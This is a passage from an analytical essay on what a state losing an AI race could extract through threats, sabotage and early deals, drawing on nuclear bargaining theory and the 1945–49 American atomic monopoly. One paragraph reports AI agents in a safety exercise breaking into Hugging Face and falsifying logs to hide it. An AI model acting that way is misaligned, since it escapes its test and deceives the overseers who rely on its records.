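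The two camps distrust each other's data. Kroenig (2013) objected that in Sechser and Fuhrmann's first results almost nothing predicted success except a show of force, and that some of their extra tests suggested weak states make more effective threats than strong ones, which he took as a sign of faulty data. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat at all. The database counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) sides with the sceptics and calls the historical evidence for nuclear superiority selective.

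Success rates are also a poor measure of bargaining power. A state that asks for 40 units and succeeds half the time does better than one that asks for 10 and succeeds equally often. States also choose which crises to enter, which *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser) argues both camps neglect. A state that can see a crisis coming stays out unless it thinks it can hold its own, so the crises that do happen are between well-matched opponents and could go either way. The effect of nuclear strength should therefore be visible mainly when a threat comes as a surprise. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), a draft of the same study, puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

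Neither side of this debate is encouraging for a state that has lost an AI race. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, its nuclear weapons would not help it obtain anything new. If Kroenig is right, nuclear superiority does help, but the leader would have it. The historical cases also don't closely match the losing state's situation. Only four of the failed nuclear threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list were made against a nuclear-armed state, and in all four the challenger was the stronger side.

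*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that superiority gives no advantage in crises between states with very unequal nuclear arsenals, which are closer to the situation of a state losing an AI race. A far weaker state usually gives way before a crisis starts, because a nuclear war would annihilate it. It resists only if giving way would threaten its existence too, and then it will accept so much risk that the stronger state holds back. A losing state could therefore expect its nuclear threats to work against an invasion or a demand for surrender, but it would probably drop a claim to part of the solar system before the leading state had to respond.

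### Sabotage also carries a risk of war

Threats to sabotage an AI project are easier to believe than threats of nuclear war, but the leading state may be able to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They add that doubts about whether sabotage would work further weaken the threat, since few governments would risk nuclear war for an attack that might achieve nothing.

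The leading state's threat to retaliate is also hard to believe. A president who started a nuclear war over a ruined training run would give up most of what the country had won. The leading state would therefore probably respond with something smaller, and the saboteur would then respond in turn, with both moves raising the risk of nuclear war.

Schelling made a similar point about limited wars, which cause direct damage and also raise the chance of a general war. Suppose a sabotage campaign would do 10 units of damage to the leader and carry a 10% risk of a nuclear war that left both sides with nothing. The leader would then expect 69.75 units (90% of 77.5) from holding out until the trailing state gave up, slightly less than the 70 it would get by giving in. With only the damage it would expect 77.5 units from holding out, and with only the risk 78.75, so neither alone would be enough to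 make it give in.

The leader can reverse this result cheaply by hardening its data centres. If the campaign then did only 5 units of damage, holding out would be worth 74.25, and the saboteur would be risking war for little gain.

### Filling an orbit with debris

A state can also threaten something that many countries use. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles, and the results varied greatly with height:

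| Test | Approximate height | Trackable pieces | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Most were still in orbit many years later |
| United States, 2008 | 250 km | About 175 | All fell within two years |
| India, 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | Nearly all fell within about three years |
| Russia, 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |

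No country made these tests to win concessions, but they suggest how a trailing state might try to. Each test slightly raises everyone's risk of a collision, and the state could offer to stop. This is closer to Schelling's rocking boat than a nuclear threat is, because the early steps kill nobody. Unlike the boat, though, a high orbit would stay dangerous after the tests stopped, because the debris would remain. In return for concessions, the state could promise only not to add more.

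Russia may be developing a much more destructive weapon. In February 2024 American officials said it was working on an anti-satellite weapon, which press reports described as a nuclear device for use in orbit. The officials have linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation. Russia denies any such plan. In April 2024 it vetoed a United Nations resolution that would have reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

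An American nuclear test in 1962 shows what such a weapon might do. The bomb exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation it left behind eventually disabled around a third of the roughly two dozen satellites then in low orbit. There are now more than 10,000 working satellites, and American companies own most of them.

Russia has far fewer satellites than the United States, so it would lose much less from a nuclear explosion in orbit, and Russia would not have to kill anyone directly. This makes the threat more believable than a threat to attack cities. But the explosion would also ruin the satellites of China, India and every other country that Russia might want on its side. Russia could use the weapon only once, and afterwards it would have many new enemies and nothing left to bargain with.

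### What Iran gained by closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran has carried out a threat against a shared good. For decades it had warned that it could close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. The warning did not deter the United States and Israel from attacking on 28 February 2026. Iran then blocked the strait, which had carried a fifth of the world's energy supplies, according to Hindustan Times' *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors amid increasing attacks* (2026).

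Iran was already at war, so it had less to lose than a state at peace. It could also do this harm gradually and stop if it got a deal, as a state can with sabotage but not with a nuclear war. Business Today's *Iran, Oman agree on new Hormuz routes* reports that traffic through the strait fell from more than 100 ships a day to about five in late August, and that oil cost more than $100 a barrel in September. Two pipelines let Saudi Arabia and the Emirates send up to 8.5 million barrels a day around the strait, less than half of what used to pass through it.

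At first the blockade seemed to benefit Iran. In June President Trump signed a peace deal with Iran. The Straits Times' *US says Strait of Hormuz toll-free under Iran deal* (2026) reported that the benefits might include a $300 billion reconstruction fund, though Iran would have to meet its commitments before receiving any money. The two sides immediately disagreed about the terms. Trump said that ships would pass "permanently toll-free", while Iran said it intended to charge them, according to The Irish Times' *Will Iran be able to charge ‘fees’ on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Iran then waived its fees for 60 days of negotiations. The South China Morning Post's *Iran waives Strait of Hormuz fees during 60-day peace negotiation period* (2026) reported that 25 commercial ships crossed on one day in June, the most since mid-April.

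The arrangement did not last. By September the strait was nearly empty again, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and negotiators in New York were discussing a plan to lift both blockades in stages, as The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026) reported. The United States rejected Iran's version because it wanted nuclear concessions sooner. Attackers hit more than 35 ships in October, more than in any earlier month of the war. In early November Iran offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States eased sanctions and released frozen Iranian assets, according to Antena 3's *Iranul anunță că ar putea redeschide Strâmtoarea Ormuz în două zile*.

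Nobody had accepted that offer by late November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tankers struck in Hormuz as Iran hold talks with Qatar* reports that negotiations had stalled and two more tankers had been damaged. Standart's *Пробив* says shipping was about 65% below its pre-war level in the week to 18 November, and found no confirmed American agreement to Iran's plan.

After nine months, Iran had got serious negotiations and a conditional promise of money, but no lasting relief from sanctions. The blockade may have made the United States more willing to sign the June deal, but it also brought a counter-blockade that Iran was poorly placed to withstand. A much weaker state can do real harm to a superpower and its allies for a long time, but the superpower may decide to put up with the harm, particularly if it badly wants to refuse what the weaker state demands.

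### China's rare-earth controls

China got more in three weeks of October 2025 with a milder threat. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. On 9 October it announced that exporters would need a licence for more of these metals. From December, even foreign companies would need China's permission to sell many products containing small amounts of them.

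President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year. In return, the United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended for a year a September rule extending export restrictions to thousands of companies owned by firms already on its blacklist.

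This threat avoided most of the problems of a nuclear one. China would have lost some export income by carrying it out, while American and European factories might have stopped. China could adjust the pressure from week to week by approving some export licences and delaying others, and it could end the harm as soon as it had a deal. The threat was also credible, because China had already restricted seven of the metals in April and car makers had run short within weeks.

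China's demands were also modest. Much of what it got only reversed measures that the United States had introduced that same year. China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans. The main American limits on selling China the best AI chips stayed in place after the meeting, even though these limits matter most for the AI race.

A trailing state could probably use threats of this kind to get tariffs lowered or a new restriction withdrawn. Such threats would work much less well for winning a permanent share of the future, because the leader can prepare for the next threat. The United States, for example, is paying for mines and magnet factories at home and has signed a minerals agreement with Australia. These will take years to replace Chinese supplies, though advanced AI could speed this up.

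## What the Soviet Union obtained while only America had the bomb

The Soviet Union after the Second World War is the nearest precedent for a state that has lost a race for a decisive weapon. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. In those four years the two countries argued over the borders and governments of much of the world, and their disputes show what the state without the bomb could still get.

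### A small arsenal against a large army

The American arsenal grew slowly at first. The political scientist Paul Avey, in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, gives these figures:

| Year | American atomic bombs | Combined explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

An official history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, gives an even lower count. It cites work by the historian David Rosenberg and puts the stockpile in April 1947 at parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

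The United States could have had many more bombs than it did. In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected to make three a month from August, which would have given the country about 50 by the end of 1946. That September the air force asked him for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy blog. But production slowed after the war ended and many of the scientists went home.

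Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these needed bases abroad to reach the Soviet Union. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the crews together could prepare two a day, so the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a practice attack. No bomber crew hit the target, and the typical miss was almost two miles.

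The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month. It already had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe, while the Western powers could gather only about ten to stop them. American intelligence rated a Soviet division as half to two thirds as strong as an American one, which still made the forces in Eastern Europe equal to 15 to 23 American divisions. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun continental Europe in two to six months.

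### The London meeting of 1945

The foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Americans and British wanted a peace treaty with Italy and more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied. The Soviet Union wanted America and Britain to recognise the pro-Soviet governments there. It also wanted a share in the control of Japan and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, now part of Libya.

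The bomb made the Soviet side harder to deal with, not easier as James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had hoped. Pechatnov (1999) published the cables that Stalin sent to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, during the meeting in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*. Stalin told Molotov to show "complete adamancy" and not to worry if the talks collapsed, since the failure would be Byrnes's. Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to reduce the bomb's value to the Americans. The meeting ended in early October without even a joint statement.

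In December Byrnes accepted the Romanian and Bulgarian governments in return for the promise of a few opposition ministers, who would have little power. The Soviet Union got only a place on an advisory council in Japan, and nothing in Libya. In August it had asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan, but gave up when President Truman refused.

Historians disagree about whether the bomb had won America anything before the London meeting. According to Gill's *Cold War Origins*, Gar Alperovitz argued that Moscow was at first more willing to yield, until the talks broke down over Romania and Bulgaria. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the Soviet Union first reacted to Hiroshima by taking a harder line, according to Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. The cables contain some evidence for each view. When the meeting opened, Stalin was still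 willing to send Marshal Zhukov to America to avoid offending Truman, but he had no intention of giving way over Romania.

### Iran and the Turkish Straits

Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war, and they stayed after the agreed departure date of 2 March 1946. Moscow wanted an oil concession. Iran complained to the new United Nations with American support, but also promised the concession, and the troops had left by May. Iran later broke its promise, and the Soviet Union did not send its troops back. Truman claimed years later that he had given Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

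Stalin also wanted to share control of the Turkish Straits, the only way out of the Black Sea. In August 1946 his government asked to revise the treaty governing them and moved modest forces into the region. Turkey refused, with American and British backing, and the Soviet Union dropped the request.

Iran and Turkey were far weaker than the Soviet Union. Stalin could probably have taken what he wanted from either, but only by risking a war with the United States.

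### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a conditional American offer to give up the monopoly. An international authority would control atomic energy everywhere, and the United States would destroy its bombs once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). An earlier American draft had deliberately avoided the question of enforcement. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Baruch added fixed penalties for violations and wanted to stop members from using their United Nations veto to escape them.

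Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to stop its project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The United States, in turn, did not want to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. It was especially unwilling because it was rapidly reducing its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, according to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department.

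In December the United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept them from taking effect.

Better terms probably would not have persuaded Stalin. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that he approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946. But he had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he mainly wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its own. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. The Soviet Union expected to catch up within a few years, so a deal that froze the race would have had to be worth more to it than having its own bomb.

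### The coup in Prague and the Berlin blockade

In early 1948 Czechoslovakia still had a coalition government, with a Communist prime minister. In February twelve non-Communist ministers resigned over Communist control of the police, hoping to force an election. The Communists put armed militias on the streets, and President Beneš accepted a government they dominated. The Soviet Union had no troops in the country but many nearby. The United States protested, but it could have reversed the coup only by going to war. The Soviet Union gained a dependable ally, but the shock helped get the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Western Europe, through Congress within weeks.

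Germany mattered much more to Stalin. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to create a West German state from their occupation zones and introduced a new currency there. Soviet forces then cut the roads, railways and waterways to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped the Western powers would abandon their plan for the new state or leave the city.

The Soviet blockade of West Berlin was carefully limited. The Western powers would have had to make the first armed move to reopen the roads. They flew in supplies instead, and Soviet aircraft largely left the flights alone. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed the air routes. The Soviets could have badly disrupted the airlift without firing a shot by jamming Western radars, but they did not. West Berliners could also still buy food and coal from the Soviet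 zone.

In July the United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, calls this the most overt use of the bomb in American diplomacy during these years. But the aircraft could not carry atomic weapons, and Soviet leaders probably knew that. Avey finds that they were as cautious before the bombers arrived as afterwards, because they already assumed that the United States would use atomic bombs in a war.

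Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949 in return for a meeting of foreign ministers, at which the Soviet Union recognised the Western powers' right to reach the city. West Germany came into being anyway, and by then the United States had committed itself through NATO to defending Western Europe.

### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In the same month, six American officers, two from each service, reported on what the planned atomic attack would do in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assumed that every bomb would reach its target in 70 Soviet urban areas within about 30 days. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently, and could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million.

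The officers did not think the attack would make the Soviet Union surrender. They expected most Soviet citizens to hate the United States more and fight harder. The country had just survived a war that killed about 26 million of its people, roughly ten times as many as the attack was expected to kill. The officers also thought the Red Army could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although it would later run short of fuel.

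Harmon and his colleagues still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly. But the bomb would be one part of a long war. In the emergency plan they approved that December, the American chiefs of staff accepted that the Western powers would lose continental Europe. Under the plan, Holloway writes, these powers would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, and later invade Europe much as they had in 1944.

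### Why the monopoly brought so little

The location of the Red Army best explains what the Soviet Union obtained. The Soviet Union kept Romania and Bulgaria, where its troops already were, and gained Czechoslovakia, which was close to those troops. It got nothing in Japan, Libya or Turkey, where its troops would have had to advance.

This fits the bargaining theory fairly well. The Red Army raised the floor on what the Soviet Union could get, since removing it from Eastern Europe would have meant a terrible war for the United States and, at least for a time, the loss of Western Europe. But the Soviet Union could not gain much more by threatening such a war, because the war would have hurt it at least as badly as the United States, and under Nash's formula such a threat gains nothing.

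The small American arsenal made the Red Army more valuable, because a few dozen bombs could not stop it. But Soviet planners still did not feel safe. Soviet spies supplied fairly accurate figures on the number of American bombs, but Gromyko recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 could do to the country's main cities. In 1950 Stalin said that a few could destroy Moscow.

American reluctance to use the bomb probably mattered too. Truman kept the bombs under civilian control. In September 1948 he approved a policy that the country must be ready to use them, but told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision again, though he would if necessary. The historian John Lewis Gaddis later called this kind of restraint "self-deterrence". The American monopoly did not push the Soviet Union out of places it already held, but Truman never gave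 Stalin an explicit nuclear ultimatum, so we can't tell from these years what one would have achieved.

Stalin's show of indifference is the least convincing explanation. He said in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but in private he called the bomb "pow-er-ful" and he spent heavily on air defence. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway said Stalin feared that if the Americans intimidated him once, they would keep trying. This explains his stubbornness in London, but not his retreats over Iran and the Straits. In Holloway's view, the bomb made the Soviet Union more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. The stubbornness also hurt Soviet interests, since the Berlin blockade helped bring about NATO.

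### The case for a preventive war

Some people in the West wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in early 1946 that, if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, made the milder case that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

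The military objection was that an attack would probably not have ended the danger. Harmon and colleagues expected that bombing would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor quickly stop the Red Army, so Western Europe would have suffered for America's preventive war. Groves's proposal also required locating and hitting the Soviet atomic plants, but bomber crews lacked detailed information about their targets.

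In mid-1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, so even a president willing to consider a preventive war had little reason to start one in 1949. It would also have been hard to persuade Americans, who had just brought their soldiers home, to attack a recent ally without provocation.

The idea of preventive war outlasted the American monopoly. NSC 68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected it on military and moral grounds. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and in September Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

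### How espionage shortened the monopoly

In October 1941, a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb, but nobody acted on it at the time. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. His doubts lasted for years. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) notes that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the United States was about to test its first bomb.

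The information from Soviet espionage became much more valuable after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, could not reveal the source of such information, so he suggested the ideas to his colleagues as promising lines of research. The first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American design.

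By common estimates, spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. The Soviet Union also needed uranium and factories, which stolen designs did not supply. The project employed more than 600,000 people by 1951, many of them mining or looking for uranium. Even with Fuchs's help, the first test came twenty months after the original target date.

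Groves had expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The following year Soviet prospectors found large deposits in their occupation zone in Germany.

### What carries over to an AI race

The United States took about three years to go from two bombs to 50, so the Soviet Union had most of the monopoly period to work on its own bomb. An AI lead could become usable much faster in some areas. For example, a developer that trained a superhuman hacking system could run thousands of copies within days, if it had the chips. Other uses would still need factories. Pimpale estimates that building the forces for a disarming strike would take two to five years, which is similar to the length of the atomic monopoly and much longer than China's present lag in AI.

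Few trailing states have a hostage as valuable to the leader as Western Europe was to the United States in 1948. Taiwan comes closest, because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and China could blockade or attack it. But the United States can make Taiwan less valuable as a hostage by building chip factories elsewhere, whereas it could not move France or West Germany out of the Red Army's reach.

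China and Russia have another advantage over Stalin because they already have nuclear weapons that can reach American cities. Brazil and Indonesia have no such weapons and no hostage, so they can take little comfort from the Soviet case.

Catching up may also be harder than it was in the 1940s. A leader in AI could use its best systems to build the next ones, whereas having atomic bombs did not help the United States invent better ones much faster. Controls on chips may last longer than Groves's hold on uranium, because prospectors can find new ore in a year or two, but a country that loses access to the best chips has to build an industry that few others have managed to create.

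The Soviet Union could strengthen its position with far fewer bombs than the United States had. It did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December, when the United States had about 170 bombs. The Soviet bombs could not yet reach most American cities, but each could have destroyed a city in Western Europe. A stolen AI model might not protect a trailing state in the same way, because a leader with far more computing power could run many more copies and use them to find and block the trailing state's plans.

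## Would a bargain struck early be kept?

Britain made an early bargain over the atomic bomb and lost most of it once the Americans no longer needed British help. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. A year later they agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. But in August 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the wartime promises, barred the sharing of nuclear secrets with any other country. In January 1948 Britain gave up its say over the bomb's use. It built its own weapon alone, and the United States resumed wide cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

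A state trailing in the AI race could have the same trouble with a deal to divide the gains. It would bargain while it could still sabotage the leader's project, but the deal would have to last long after the leader became dominant and the threat of sabotage no longer worked.

### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't bind itself to honour today's division once it is stronger. Its rival may then prefer to fight now, even if both know war is wasteful and neither has misjudged the other's strength.

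Fearon adds that a concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because holding them would have made it easier for Stalin to demand more, and a war followed. A trailing state would have a similar reason to refuse if the leading state asked it to dismantle its means of sabotage as part of a deal.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell worked out when a shift in power leads to war. The growing state can try to keep the peace by giving its rival more now. This fails if the rival stands to lose more from the shift than the growing state can give it in time. A large and sudden shift may therefore rule out a settlement that a slower one would allow.

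In the example of a deal worth 100 units, the trailing state gets 12.5 if it waits, and the leader gets 87.5. Suppose that sabotage now has an even chance of success. Success would leave each state with 40 units, while failure would leave the leader with 60 and the trailing state with nothing. On average, the trailing state would get 20 units from sabotage, so it prefers sabotage to waiting. The leader would get 50 on average, and the remaining 30 would be lost.

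A deal that gave the leader 70 units and the trailing state 30 would be better for both than sabotage. The leader would do even better if its rival waited, but the rival has no reason to. Once the leader is dominant, however, it can cut the trailing state's share to 12.5 units. The trailing state expects this, so it rejects the deal and attacks, leaving the leader with an expected 50 units instead of 70. Because the leader loses those 20 units by being free to break its promise, it has its own reason to look for a way to bind itself.

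The trailing state doesn't have to be certain that the leader will keep its promise. If it thinks the leader will do so with probability q, the deal is worth 12.5 + 17.5q to it, which is more than 20 when q is above about 43%. If the leader could later take everything, q would have to be above two thirds.

### Paying before the leader is safe

One remedy is to transfer assets in stages, starting early. Suppose the leader hands over the 30 units in ten instalments of 3 and can't take any back. Under Nash's solution, each unit transferred adds a full unit to what the trailing state can later count on, because it raises what that state would have without a deal and lowers what the leader would have. After three instalments, the trailing state can expect 21.5 units even if the leader then stops the transfers, which is more than it would get from sabotage. After two, it could expect only 18.5,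 so it would attack.

Most of the 100 units don't exist yet, and the leader can't hand over space industry it hasn't built. It could transfer chips and AI models now, but these might help the trailing state pull ahead, and then the leader would be the one relying on a promise. Money would be less dangerous for the leader to give, but also easier for it to take back. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad. After the leader became dominant, the trailing state would have to protect its payments itself. It could probably do so only for assets on its own territory, and only while its nuclear deterrent still worked.

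*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a variant in which neither side becomes dominant. The two states grow at the same pace, and each retaliates against small violations before they add up. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The paper notes, however, that a state might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away, and if it succeeded, nobody would be left to retaliate.

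### Inspectors and shared controls

Outside inspectors could tell the trailing state when the leader was breaking the deal. This would help only while the trailing state could still do something about it.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows the use and limits of such arrangements. It restricted missile defences so that neither superpower could escape retaliation, and each side could check the other's compliance by satellite. The United States left in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. Russia couldn't prevent this, but it had the means to respond. When Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and other weapons designed to get around missile defences in 2018, he cited the American withdrawal. A state facing a dominant leader in AI would have no such response.

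Joint control goes further, because it would stop either state from using the decisive AI system alone. Goldstein and Salib have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI together. The Forethought paper also considers a joint military force, run by AI systems bound to enforce the treaty. It notes that a world police force has never been feasible, because political actors would compete above all to capture it, but suggests AI controllers might be harder to corrupt.

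Whether the bargain was kept would depend largely on where the machines were. Britain had a veto over the atomic bomb on paper, but the bombs were in American hands. If the shared system ran in data centres in the leader's country, the leader's soldiers could seize them. A better arrangement would put half the hardware in each country and make the system unusable without both halves. The trailing state could then enforce the deal by switching off its half, but only until the leader copied the system or trained a replacement.

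### An AI that enforces the deal

An AI built to serve an agreed charter might be the only enforcer whose power grew along with the leader's. The Forethought paper describes how each state could put an AI in charge of retaliation, instructed to answer small violations with small punishments. A state might even install a system that could damage its own country if its government broke the deal. In the worked example, the leader gains 17.5 units by cutting its rival's share, so the expected damage would have to be larger than that to deter it.

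The trailing state would need to check that the AI would act against its owner, and that the leader had no second system without the charter. Nobody can yet do the first check with much confidence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. If a developer can't keep its own agents inside a test, a foreign government has little reason to stake its future on such agents enforcing a treaty. The leader would have doubts too, since it would be letting an AI decide whether the leader had cheated.

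Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a version that needs no special machinery. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained, and would leave the punishment to the future superintelligence. If the agreement was well known, it would be in the AI's training data, and a system that shared human ideas of fairness might refuse to reward its makers for breaking it. In the example, if the penalty was 35 units, twice what the leader had gained by cheating, a chance of just over 50% that the AI would impose it would be enough to deter the leader.

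Manheim accepts that an AI might care only about what its makers want, but he thinks building one would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it, and he hopes most developers would not try. But a leader that meant to break its promise would prefer this kind of AI, and could call its obedience a safety feature. The proposal is also mainly about agreements not to build superintelligence recklessly. An AI with a sense of fairness might be less willing to defend a division that one side had won by threatening sabotage, which it could see as blackmail. Manheim claims only that such an agreement would improve incentives "at least marginally", which seems right.

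### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The Forethought paper's main argument is that while two powers are unsure which of them will become dominant, each can gain by insuring itself against losing.

In the paper's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. The winner of the race will control 10,000 and the loser 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Both value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. On this scale 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000, so each would be equally happy with the race or a guaranteed 100 units. If they agree to share equally, each gets 5,000.

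Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, says that such early deals tend to reflect "mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". At even odds this is true, because neither side is in a stronger position. But bargaining power returns as soon as the odds shift. Applying Nash's solution to the same example gives these results:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Trailing state's share of the 10,000 |
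|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 75% | 1,000 | about 2,640 |
| 90% | about 4,000 | about 1,150 |
| 99% | about 9,100 | about 150 |

According to the paper, both sides would prefer an equal split to a race until one side's chance of winning passed about 92%. A leader with a 90% chance would accept an equal split if it had to, but it could probably bargain for much more. A trailing state therefore has good reason to seek a deal early. Even when the leader's chance is 90%, though, the trailing state would be far better off with 1,150 units than with a one in ten chance of winning and a nine in ten chance of ending up with a single unit.

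These large gains depend on how much states dislike risk. If each state valued every additional unit as much as the last, the race would be worth about 5,000 units to each at even odds, and an equal split would save them only the costs of racing. A government that wanted its own values to shape the whole future might value units this way.

Uncertainty also makes a deal easier to sign, but not easier to keep. According to the paper, once one side is confident of taking most of the resources for itself, it will have a strong reason to break the deal, and sanctions or a bad reputation won't deter it. The author is unsure whether the available methods of enforcement would work, but is "more hopeful than not". If enforcement wouldn't work, both sides would know this when they signed, and the deal would be worth little to either.

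### The danger of settling too much too soon

The most serious objection to early deals is that governments would be dividing resources they don't yet understand, perhaps on the advice of AI systems they can't check. The paper compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A trailing state short of money could sell its claim on space in the same way.

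As safeguards, the paper suggests limiting a deal to certain resources, or to those likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. The paper also suggests that parties could agree to cancel a deal if a trusted future AI found that they had badly misjudged it.

But these safeguards make the commitment problem worse. If a deal expires after 20 years, the new terms will reflect the power each side has by then, so both have a reason to race for the stronger position before they renegotiate. A clause for cancelling bad deals would give a dominant leader a respectable way to leave the deal. In the online discussion of the summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that states might agree only on general principles and let wiser successors interpret them fairly. The trailing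 state would then depend on the fairness of successors whom the leader might have chosen.

Other readers doubted that dividing resources was the right aim. One preferred a jointly built superintelligence, because two blocs that had split up space could still threaten and fight each other. Michael Dickens thought that if the two countries could cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. While such a agreement held, it would avoid the commitment problem because nobody would become dominant, but it would also delay any division of resources.

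The paper presents voluntary deals as hurting nobody outside them. That is doubtful if two countries divide up the solar system and India, Brazil and Russia get nothing. Any excluded state that could still sabotage the project would have a reason to do so.

### What the United States and China have agreed

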